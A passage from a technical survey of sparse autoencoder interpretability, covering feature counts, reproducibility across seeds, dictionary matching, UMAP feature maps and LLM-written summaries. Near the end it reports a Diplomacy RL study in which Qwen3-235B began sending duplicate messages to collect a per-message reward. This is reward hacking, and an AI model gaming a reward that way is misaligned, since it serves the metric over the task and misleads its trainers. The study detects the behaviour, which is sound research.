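Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. They speculate that $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, because firing frequencies in two Gemma Scope dictionaries fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on a log scale. But the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put Gemma Scope in the harmless case. Both interpretations assume that features and concepts correspond one to one, which is itself uncertain.

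Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence against the problem comes from artificial data in which the concept's strength varied as well as its value. On this data, which they consider more realistic, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension, or four for a circle.

The number of features an SAE uses to represent one concept can also depend on the sparsity setting. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations made from concepts of known dimension. With 64 active features per input, about 32 features accounted for most of the SAE's representation of a 16-dimensional concept. With 32 active features, the number rose to 647, and the SAE reconstructed the concept much less accurately. For four-dimensional concepts, the number was about eight at both settings.

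### Very close neighbours in Gemma Scope

If an SAE packed many features onto one circle, each would have a neighbour pointing almost the same way. A histogram of every feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour should have a peak close to 1. For comparison, a random direction's cosine with the nearest of $N$ other random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$, or about 0.1 for a dictionary of 262,144 features on Gemma 2 2B.

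Michaud and colleagues plotted this histogram for Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of that model. The cosines were much higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. Some dictionaries had a small bump at the right-hand end, with 10 to 100 features above 0.97. The team checked these features in one dictionary and found that each one's nearest neighbour was dead, meaning it had not fired once in over 250 million tokens.

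Anyone who compared only the weights would take these pairs for duplicates or a finely divided manifold, but only one feature in each pair is active. Many of the active features fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to divide up a manifold during training and then shut off one of two features that had moved too close together, but they have not tested this.

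The histogram looked different for Inception-v1, an older image model, where a sizeable share of features had a very close neighbour. These features could be duplicates instead of parts of a manifold, because the penalty on those SAEs does little to discourage duplicates. A histogram without a peak does not rule out manifolds. If twelve features are evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours is only 0.87, and with four features it is 0.

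### Counting groups instead of features

Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B cover known manifolds by adding features one at a time and measuring how much of the manifold they reconstructed. In the five SAE designs they trained, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. They call this dilution, because the manifold is spread across many overlapping features.

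Ising couplings measure how strongly two features are related after accounting for the others, and they can help identify groups of features that represent the same manifold. Features that jointly span a manifold tend to have positive couplings, those that divide it into separate parts tend to have negative ones, and diluted groups have both. A program therefore has to group features by the strength of their couplings, whether positive or negative. On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the recovered groups matched the true ones, but the method is less reliable on real models.

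Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of two published SAEs to measure how much the features in a group share dimensions. They kept clusters with more than three features and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance within each. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. The circle of months, with 12 features in 2 dimensions, would have a ratio of 6.

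The study gives no baseline for these ratios. Seven directions at equal angles to one another vary equally along six dimensions around their average, so five dimensions hold 83% of the variance. That gives a ratio of 7/5, or 1.4, even though the directions share no low-dimensional structure. A median of 1.67 is therefore only weak evidence of redundancy. The two figures also can't be compared, because the team formed clusters differently for each model, linking directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 for Mistral-7B and using spectral clustering for GPT-2. It also wouldn't make sense to divide the size of the whole dictionary by 1.67, since the ratio describes only the features in these clusters.

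Groups can also be too broad. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE replaces single features with small groups of directions that switch on together. In GPT-2, one such group responds to days, months, years and seasons. Counting that group as one concept would be as questionable as counting each of the 77 features they selected in an ordinary Mistral-7B SAE for responding to month names as a separate concept.

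### Reporting the count

The effective size of a dictionary is the number of units left after removing dead features and merging redundant ones. It depends on the rules for both steps, so a useful report gives the rules along with the number. An invented example might read:

Of 16,384 features, 15,200 fired at least ten times on 10 million tokens of the Pile. Two of these features belong to the same group if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. This gives 13,900 groups, including groups of one. A cut-off of 0.6 gives 12,100 groups, and 0.8 gives 14,700. The largest group has 85 features. Among random directions of the same number and dimension, no two have a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more.

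The size of the largest group shows whether long chains of neighbours have merged unlike features. The results at other cut-offs show how much the total depends on using 0.7. A researcher who counts dimensions instead should count them within each group, because a GPT-2 small dictionary can't span more than 768 dimensions however many concepts it holds. The 13,900 units are groups of similar directions. To call them concepts, a researcher also has to check a sample for mixed features and say whether the twelve months count as twelve concepts or one.

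## Would a second dictionary show the same features?

A count such as 13,900 groups describes one training run, and training with another seed may give a dictionary with different features in a different order. To find out how much of an analysis would hold for a second run, researchers first have to work out which features in the two dictionaries correspond.

### Aligning two dictionaries

The simplest method takes each feature in dictionary A and finds the feature in dictionary B with the most similar decoder direction. Suppose each dictionary has two features, with these cosine similarities:

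| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

B1 is the best match for both A1 and A2, so the average best match is 0.875. If we start from B instead, A1 is the best match for B1 and A2 is the best match for B2, so the average is 0.60.

One-to-one assignment gives every feature its own partner. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity,

$$\max_\pi\sum_i\cos\left(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

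and the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all. Here there are only two. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 averages 0.60, and the reverse averages 0.525, so the algorithm picks the first. A2 gets a partner it barely resembles because B1 is taken.

Optimal transport lets one feature correspond in part to several. Each feature gets a weight, such as its share of the dictionary's total activity, and a plan $P$ sets how much of feature $i$'s weight goes to feature $j$:

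$$\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\cos(d_i,d'_j),\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=b_j$$

Suppose A1 and A2 each have a weight of 0.5, B1 has 0.8, and B2 has 0.2. The best plan sends all of A1 to B1 and splits A2, with 60% going to B1 and 40% to B2. The average similarity is then 0.765. With equal weights, the best plan would be the one-to-one pairing.

If A1 and A2 are narrower versions of B1, the one-to-one score of 0.60 understates the agreement. If they are duplicates, the best-match score of 0.875 does not show that A has nothing like B2. In real dictionaries, the choice between the two scores often matters little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got almost the same share of reproducible features with both methods, because most features' one-to-one partner was also their best match. Matching on activations instead of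 directions can also lead to the same conclusions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranks several training methods by how consistent their dictionaries are, and gets the same ranking whether it matches features by decoder direction or by each feature's average activation on 50,000 images.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

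The overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active features per token, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activations shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared between ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2, but those dictionaries were smaller.

Features also differ in how reproducible they are. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for nine in total. About 35% of features were missing from all eight of the other SAEs. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight.

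A feature that appears in only one run can still have a good label. One such feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to word fragments. A researcher looking for legal features in the second dictionary might therefore have concluded that the model did not represent this one.

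These figures may overstate the agreement an independent team would find, because both runs saw the same text in the same order. Sharing the starting weights can inflate agreement further. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, so similarity between two of those dictionaries may come partly from the shared seed.

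### A stability score for each feature

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, differing only in their starting weights, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. They chose one SAE as the anchor and scored each of its features by the share of the other $N$ = 95 dictionaries that contained a close match:

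$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[\max_j\cos\left(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge0.7\right]$$

They call a feature stable if this score is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The average score was about 0.75, so the remaining 38%, which are neither reliably present nor reliably absent, must average between 0.6 and 0.7. The overall average is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models and layers, and this score doesn't use the encoder.

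To compare what stable and unstable features contribute, the team removed random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable features still lowered the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The same pattern held for GPT-2's next-token predictions when the team put the reduced reconstructions into the model. But stable features also reach higher activation values, so part of this difference may reflect how much each feature adds to the reconstruction.

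Stable and unstable features also tend to have different labels. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, 39% of the unstable ones had a label containing the word "substring", compared with 11% of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in the labels of 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones. Typical examples are an unstable feature for "wr" at the start of words and a stable one for "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its label alone in 88 of 100 cases. A count of spelling features is therefore more likely to change with the seed than a count of phrase features.

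Changing the SAE design altered both the stability and the quality of the reconstruction:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

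The ReLU dictionary is the most reproducible but captures the least, so its high agreement does not make it the most faithful description of the model. As training for the TopK dictionaries increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, their unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Different features in the same subspace

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of many equally good ways to describe the same part of the activations. For example, on the circle of months, one SAE could place its features at the twelve months and another halfway between them, and both sets would cover the same plane.

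Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic test of this idea. Their artificial activations had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost every time. The 20 in the plane scored only about 0.25, although the SAEs tended to find the plane itself.

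A cosine cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so four evenly spaced features would be enough to match any direction in a plane. If the team used the same cut-off here, we would expect a score of 0.25 from SAEs that each had just one feature lying entirely in the plane, pointing in a random direction. So the SAEs probably did more than rotate a full set of features, and they may also have mixed the plane with other directions.

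The pattern in GPT-2 is similar but less clear-cut. One dictionary's unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and the main directions of that space captured another seed's unstable features almost as well as those features' own main directions did. But the space is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 (59–65% of the activation's 768 dimensions), and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism behind instability, without claiming that it accounts for every unstable feature.

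If this explanation is right, some findings will hold when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed, even if individual features don't reappear. A researcher could report that a dictionary has a reproducible subspace for parts of words, but should not assume that the features dividing it up mean anything.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would reappear in others (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained three TopK SAEs with different seeds at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable. With 256, only 3.4% were, partly because nearly four-fifths of the dictionary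 fired too rarely to analyse. Of the rest, only about 16% were stable.

The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.816 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. Combining six statistics gave 0.869. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, although the team had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to arrange the features differently.

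A feature in a crowded region could easily have a match above 0.7 that isn't its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues tested the matches by comparing activations. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a median of 0.03 or less. Rotating the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys the correspondence, left no matches.

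The predictor would still need checking before anyone used it on a new dictionary. One fitted after 50 million training tokens scored only 0.697 on the same model after a billion tokens. The test also excluded the features that are probably hardest to classify, those that matched in only one of the two other runs.

### Do matched features do the same thing?

Features with similar directions can behave quite differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare features in three ways: by their decoder directions, by their activations, and by how the model's output changes when each one is removed. For activation values $h_j$ and $h_k$, the second measure is

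$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}$$

They prove that the first two measures can give opposite results. Two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and identical activations, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. If the rest of the model were linear, the third measure would be $\rho_{jk}$ multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the model transforms them, so it could never exceed $\rho_{jk}$. The Pythia features for "the" and for possessives, which point in similar directions but rarely fire together, would score close to zero.

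Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the activations, separately removed its one-to-one match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passed if this error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder directions were random.

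A similar calculation at the layer where the SAE sits shows why the usual cut-off of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. If $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the activation similarity, and $r$ the ratio of the features' overall strengths, the error at that layer is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

This layer-level error is at least $1-c^2\rho^2$ for given $c$ and $\rho$. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 would therefore have an error of at least 0.51 even if they fired in perfect proportion, and an error of 0.25 or less requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Predictions based on this error were wrong about the outcome of Li's output test for at most 1.3% of matched pairs in each setting. A feature that counts as shared at 0.7 may be good evidence that both dictionaries represent something similar, but a researcher can't assume that removing either dictionary's version would have the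 same effect.

### Partial matches between whole dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to compare whole dictionaries. A feature's activation energy is its average squared activation, and its weight is its share of the dictionary's total energy. The penalty for moving weight between features $j$ and $k$ is $2(1-\rho_{jk})$. A small extra term helps spread the weight out, which makes the transport plan easier to compute.

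The plan handles splitting better than one-to-one matching does. Suppose a feature in one dictionary becomes two features in another that never fire together, one with 80% of the original's energy and the other with 20%. Ignoring all other features, the plan divides the original feature 80 to 20. The activation similarities are the square roots of these shares, 0.89 and 0.45, so one-to-one matching with a cut-off of 0.7 would match the first part and leave the second as an orphan. Absorption also shows up as a share. If a "dog" feature takes 40% of the "animal" feature's energy, the plan assigns 40% of the original "animal" feature's weight to "dog".

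For example, two small dictionaries for a model that writes children's stories each contain a feature that responds to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sends 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second's weight, because the second has 1.8 times as much energy. A yes-or-no answer to whether they are the same feature would leave out this difference.

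Weighting by energy also shows where dictionaries disagree. In dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 features for three language models, the weakest features held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the total measured disagreement. The strongest features held about 50% of the energy but accounted for only 16–29% of the disagreement. This fits the finding that unstable features in GPT-2 tend to be rare and weak.

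### Training for agreement

Some researchers have tried to change SAE training so that different seeds agree more. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that in standard SAEs, many features have encoder and decoder vectors that are almost perpendicular. Their method requires every feature to satisfy

$$w_i\cdot d_i=1$$

If a feature fires alone, has no constant terms and reconstructs an activation perfectly, this product has to be 1. The method learns a free vector $a_i$ for each feature and adds just enough of the decoder direction to meet the condition:

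$$w_i=a_i+\frac{1-a_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i$$

On Gemma 2 2B, TopK dictionaries of 65,000 features trained this way had more similar directions across seeds throughout training and almost no dead features. It is unclear why the condition helps so much, since it removes only one degree of freedom from an encoder vector with over 2,000 entries. Part of the gain may come from having fewer dead features with poor matches, because the score averages the best match of every feature. This could raise the score even if the working features became no more reproducible.

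Brzozowski and Chung also dispute an earlier remedy, the archetypal SAE, which ties features to representative points in the training data. They say its reported stability came from giving every run the same initial points.

Gerasimov and colleagues kept the training method but pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable again during that training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can help with reconstruction. The method requires several SAEs.

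### One dictionary for several models

Dictionaries for different language models are harder to compare, because the models' activations have different dimensions and a cosine between them has no meaning. Researchers can correlate the features' activations on the same text or train a single dictionary for all the models.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared set of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. The method runs the models on the same stretch of text, adds up their scaled feature values, and makes the 128 features with the highest totals active for every model. In half of the training steps, it selects the features using only one randomly chosen model's values,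 so that the dictionary also works with a single model. The loss also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from another model's feature values.

The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained. Its feature activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features matched afterwards between separate SAEs. When 128 features were selected independently for each of the four models, an average of 59 were common to all four. Labels often transferred from one model to another, but the features' effects on the output were only moderately consistent across models.

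This is weak evidence that the models already had the same features, since the training rewards agreement. Attaching a new model to the frozen dictionary is a stricter test, and held-out models reached about 98% of the explained variance of their own SAEs. But the new model's encoder learns to follow the features the original models selected. Ognev and colleagues also report that three seeds differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance, but dictionaries with quite different features can reconstruct equally well.

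*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four models into a common space and trains one SAE there. For the same input, any two models' sets of 32 active features had a Jaccard index of about 0.6, so they shared about 24 features. A fully shared dictionary can hide real differences between models, so *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each model a private set of features in addition to a shared set.

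### Which results to repeat, and how to report them

Summary statistics such as explained variance and L0 (the average number of active features) change little between seeds, so a few runs are enough to confirm them. In one of Li's settings, L0 ranged from 552 to 554 across five SAEs.

Results that depend on which features the SAE happened to learn need more care. These include the number of features in a category, which concepts have a matching feature, the clusters and the parent–child links. Repeating the analysis on other dictionaries matters most for claims that something is missing, because a concept without a feature in one dictionary may have one in another. Anyone who calls a particular feature important should say how many other runs contain it.

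For a count, the report should give the result from each seed as well as the average. If five dictionaries contain 410, 380, 455, 398 and 427 legal features, the mean is 414 and the standard deviation is 29. A 95% interval for the mean runs from about 378 to 450, but a sixth dictionary could plausibly contain from about 327 to 501. Someone who wants to know what another run would show needs the second range. Dictionaries with similar counts may still contain different legal features, so the report should also give the share that match.

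More text does not reduce the variation between seeds. In Suvorikova and colleagues' small story-writing model, dictionaries from different seeds disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals, by 0.026. With five seeds, the 95% interval was 0.023 to 0.030 when it allowed only for the choice of documents, and 0.016 to 0.037 when it allowed for the choice of seeds. The ten pairs of dictionaries are not independent, because each dictionary appears in four of them, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore left out one seed at a time and measured how much the result changed.

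If the claim is about a kind of model and not one particular model, the model's training is another source of variation. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained three networks for each physics problem and three SAEs for each network, to compare variation between networks with variation between SAEs.

The report should also give the matching rule and make clear whether the share covers the whole dictionary or only the features that fire often enough to analyse. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best match, the share of features with a match above 0.7, and the share that also pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. But the paper ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a match, even though the two features in an antipodal pair fire on different tokens.

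## How are the findings turned into maps and reports?

The labels, groups and matches for one dictionary can fill thousands of rows, more than most people will read. Researchers condense them into two-dimensional maps, which place similar features near one another, and into written summaries, which a language model often drafts. Both leave out most of the detail and can show patterns that were not in the data.

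### How UMAP draws a map

Most feature maps use UMAP, a method that McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018). The researcher first chooses a vector for each feature, such as its decoder direction or its label embedding (the vector that a separate model computes from the label).

UMAP then finds each feature's $k$ nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from feature $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbour, the weight is

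$$w_{j\mid i}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that feature $i$'s weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ can differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$, so UMAP combines them into one, $w_{ij}=w_{j\mid i}+w_{i\mid j}-w_{j\mid i}\,w_{i\mid j}$.

The last step places the features on a plane. UMAP turns each distance on the map into a closeness $v_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and moves the points to reduce

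$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\ln\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\ln\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term pulls linked features together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) attributes the method's success at separating existing clusters to this balance.

### Which distances survive

The weights do not record how close a feature's neighbours are in absolute terms. With $k$ = 3, a feature whose neighbours are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives them weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. A feature whose nearest neighbours are much farther away, at 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, gives them the same weights, so the two features can look equally crowded on the map.

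*Ptolemy* (2026), a system that maps data analyses, ranks the features of a UMAP map by how reliable they are. Nearness between close neighbours is the most reliable, and cluster membership is reliable because it depends on that nearness. A large distance shows that two points are unrelated but not how unrelated they are, and a point's absolute position has no meaning.

Even the nearest neighbours on a flat map can be wrong, because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between features. Suppose twenty features for kinds of animal have each absorbed the "animal" direction, so that each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with the others. All twenty are closer to "animal" than to one another. On a flat map, at most five points can be closer to a central point than to one another, so the map must misplace some of the twenty. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*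 (2025), which studies t-SNE, an older method related to UMAP, cites a proof that any map with a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

The clusters on a map also need checking. *DRtool* (2025) warns that both methods can show clusters in data that have none. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that practitioners commonly interpret the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances.

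A map is easier to judge if it comes with a measure of its own accuracy. One such measure is the share of each feature's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest on the map:

$$R=\frac{1}{10N}\sum_i\left|\mathcal N_i^{\text{original}}\cap\mathcal N_i^{\text{map}}\right|$$

A random layout of 16,384 features would score about 0.0006, so even an $R$ of 0.3 would mean that the map preserves a lot of local structure. However, 70% of the true neighbours would still not appear nearby on the map.

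### Goodfire's map of Llama 3.3 70B

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a 2024 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents an interactive UMAP map of SAE features from an intermediate layer. The map has clusters for biomedical knowledge, programming, physics, cognitive biases, and letters and sounds. Placeholders, citations and name prefixes also form a group. One cluster contains closely related behaviour features, and Goodfire had not yet verified that they affect the model differently.

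Features for special formatting tokens and for text that recurs in every chat (such as the model's knowledge cutoff date) form small islands away from the centre of the map. Goodfire offers two possible explanations. Formatting tokens often have very large activations, so their features may also have large magnitudes and lie far from the rest. Alternatively, the model and the SAE may have memorised this text because it occurs so often, and therefore represent it differently.

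The first explanation works only if the map's distances depend on vector length. Cosine distance ignores length, and label embeddings contain no information about it. The post does not specify which vectors or distance measure the map uses, so a reader can't tell whether this explanation is possible. The width of the gap is not evidence for either explanation, because UMAP pushes weakly linked groups apart.

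The map covers the features Goodfire offered through its API, a service for using the model from code. The company had removed about 3.5% of the dictionary, including dead features and ones it considered harmful. It also trained the SAE only on internet chat data, so a subject that rarely comes up in chats could be missing from the map but present in the model. Goodfire has since deprecated the API and the demo.

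### Three tools for exploring a dictionary

Newer tools try to make such maps easier to use and check. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name.

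| | Concept Explorer | SAE Semantic Explorer | ConceptViz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 36,864 from SmolLM2 | About 65,000 per layer from Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 per layer from Gemma 2 2B |
| Starting point | The whole dictionary | A list of concepts | A typed query |
| Vectors on the map | Label embeddings | SAE feature vectors | Label embeddings |
| Grouping | Landmarks at several scales | Overlapping balls | 10, 30 or 90 clusters |
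| Evaluation | The developers' own example | The developers' own examples | Two expert examples and a study of 12 students |

Concept Explorer reduces crowding by drawing several maps at different scales. It builds UMAP's neighbour graph and runs random walks on it, choosing each link with probability proportional to its weight. The features the walks visit most often become landmarks on a coarser map. Two landmarks are close if they represent overlapping sets of features, and selecting a landmark opens a detailed map of its features.

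Labels are the only input to this layout, so a fault in the labelling can produce a region of the map. GPT-5 mini wrote the labels from passages in which double angle brackets marked the activating token. Several labels treat the brackets as part of the text, including one that describes "short interface/command tokens highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". On the detailed map, a subcluster contains placeholder markers made of these same brackets. Some of the features may respond to real brackets, but the labelling prompt probably caused at least some of these descriptions. Repeating the labelling with a different marker would test this.

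Concept Explorer also encourages users to look for rare concepts among isolated points and landmarks with small sets. On a map of labels, these are features with unusual descriptions, and the features may or may not fire rarely.

SAE Semantic Explorer leaves out most of the dictionary and shows only the features that match a list the user loads, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. A feature matches if its label has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with an item on the list. The tool shows the matching features on a UMAP map and in a ball mapper graph. To build the graph, it chooses some features as centres and draws a ball around each, so that the balls together cover every matching feature. Each ball becomes a node, and the tool links two nodes if their balls share a feature. This method groups features by their original distances, without first flattening them onto a plane.

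In one example, two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space. The graph puts them in the same node, but UMAP distorts the distance between them. By default, the program shrinks the graph's balls until no node has more than five features, which favours small groups. This limit could partly explain why the developers report several small clusters in the graph of the middle layers where UMAP shows two large ones. They also trace a path of overlapping balls between mathematics and computer science, but do not test how often such paths connect unrelated subjects.

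ConceptViz gives users more ways to check a label. For each sampled passage, it compares the feature's activation with the similarity between the passage and the label. High activation with low similarity suggests that the label leaves something out. For a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", one such passage was about a factory. Users can also test the feature on their own text, or steer the model with it and see how the output changes.

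The 12 students used ConceptViz to find a feature for negative emotions and then explored a subject of their choice. They rated ConceptViz highly, with averages on ten questions ranging from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. However, the study can't show that the map helped them, because the results do not include how many students found a suitable feature and ConceptViz was not compared with another tool, such as a plain search box.

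### What Neuronpedia exports

Researchers can build their own maps from data on Neuronpedia, the public website for browsing features. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) listed over 4 terabytes of downloadable data on 11 models when the site became open source in March 2025, with more than 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. The export tools cover activations, labels and metadata. Neuronpedia offers complete downloads for some SAEs and provides others on request, and researchers can also fetch data through an API (Neuronpedia, *API and Exports*).

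Three billion activations for 60 million features is about 50 per feature. A typical feature in the Gemma dictionary described earlier fires on thousands of tokens in a sample of 4 million, so the downloads must contain selected examples instead of full activation tables. These examples are enough for mapping labels or reading how a feature fires in context. A researcher has to run the model and the SAE again to measure co-activation, or to measure firing rates on other text.

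A feature's page also records how Neuronpedia produced its data. For example, the page for one Llama 3.1 8B feature lists the text collection, the sample size (24,576 passages of 128 tokens each), the dictionary size, the layer and the model that wrote the label. Anyone who reuses the data should copy these settings into their report.

### Written summaries of many features

A language model can also read the labels of a group of features, usually with some examples, and write one description for the group. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to study how the behaviour of Qwen3-235B changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. Qwen3-235B was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

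The team ran 900 game transcripts from 25 successive training batches through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded the activations of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with about 262,000 features. The features therefore describe the text that Qwen3 wrote, not Qwen3's internal activity. The analysis had four steps:

1. Add up or average each feature's activations on the player's own words in a game, and correlate the result with the training batch.
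2. Have a language model label the features with the strongest correlations and rate how interesting each one is, from 1 to 5.
3. Discard features rated below 3, and have a language model group the rest by behaviour.
4. Turn each group into a hypothesis, such as that the player increasingly adopts the persona of Napoleon.

For comparison, a second method summarised the transcripts without an SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each transcript from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined each batch's 36 summaries into one 10,000-token summary. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses.

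The reward included 0.02 points per message, and one SAE feature showed that the player had started sending duplicate messages. While investigating, the team found that the player also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Another feature tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. It separated a successful training run from a failed one at batch 6, but their rewards did not diverge until batch 9. Only two runs were compared, so this does not show that the feature would predict failure in others.

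### Did the hypotheses help?

Three developers of the game environment rated hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. In a harder test, language models and then 32 volunteers saw two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later, with and without a hypothesis to guide them.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Significant gain for language models | Gain for volunteers | Average change for volunteers |
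|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 | +9 points |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | – | – |
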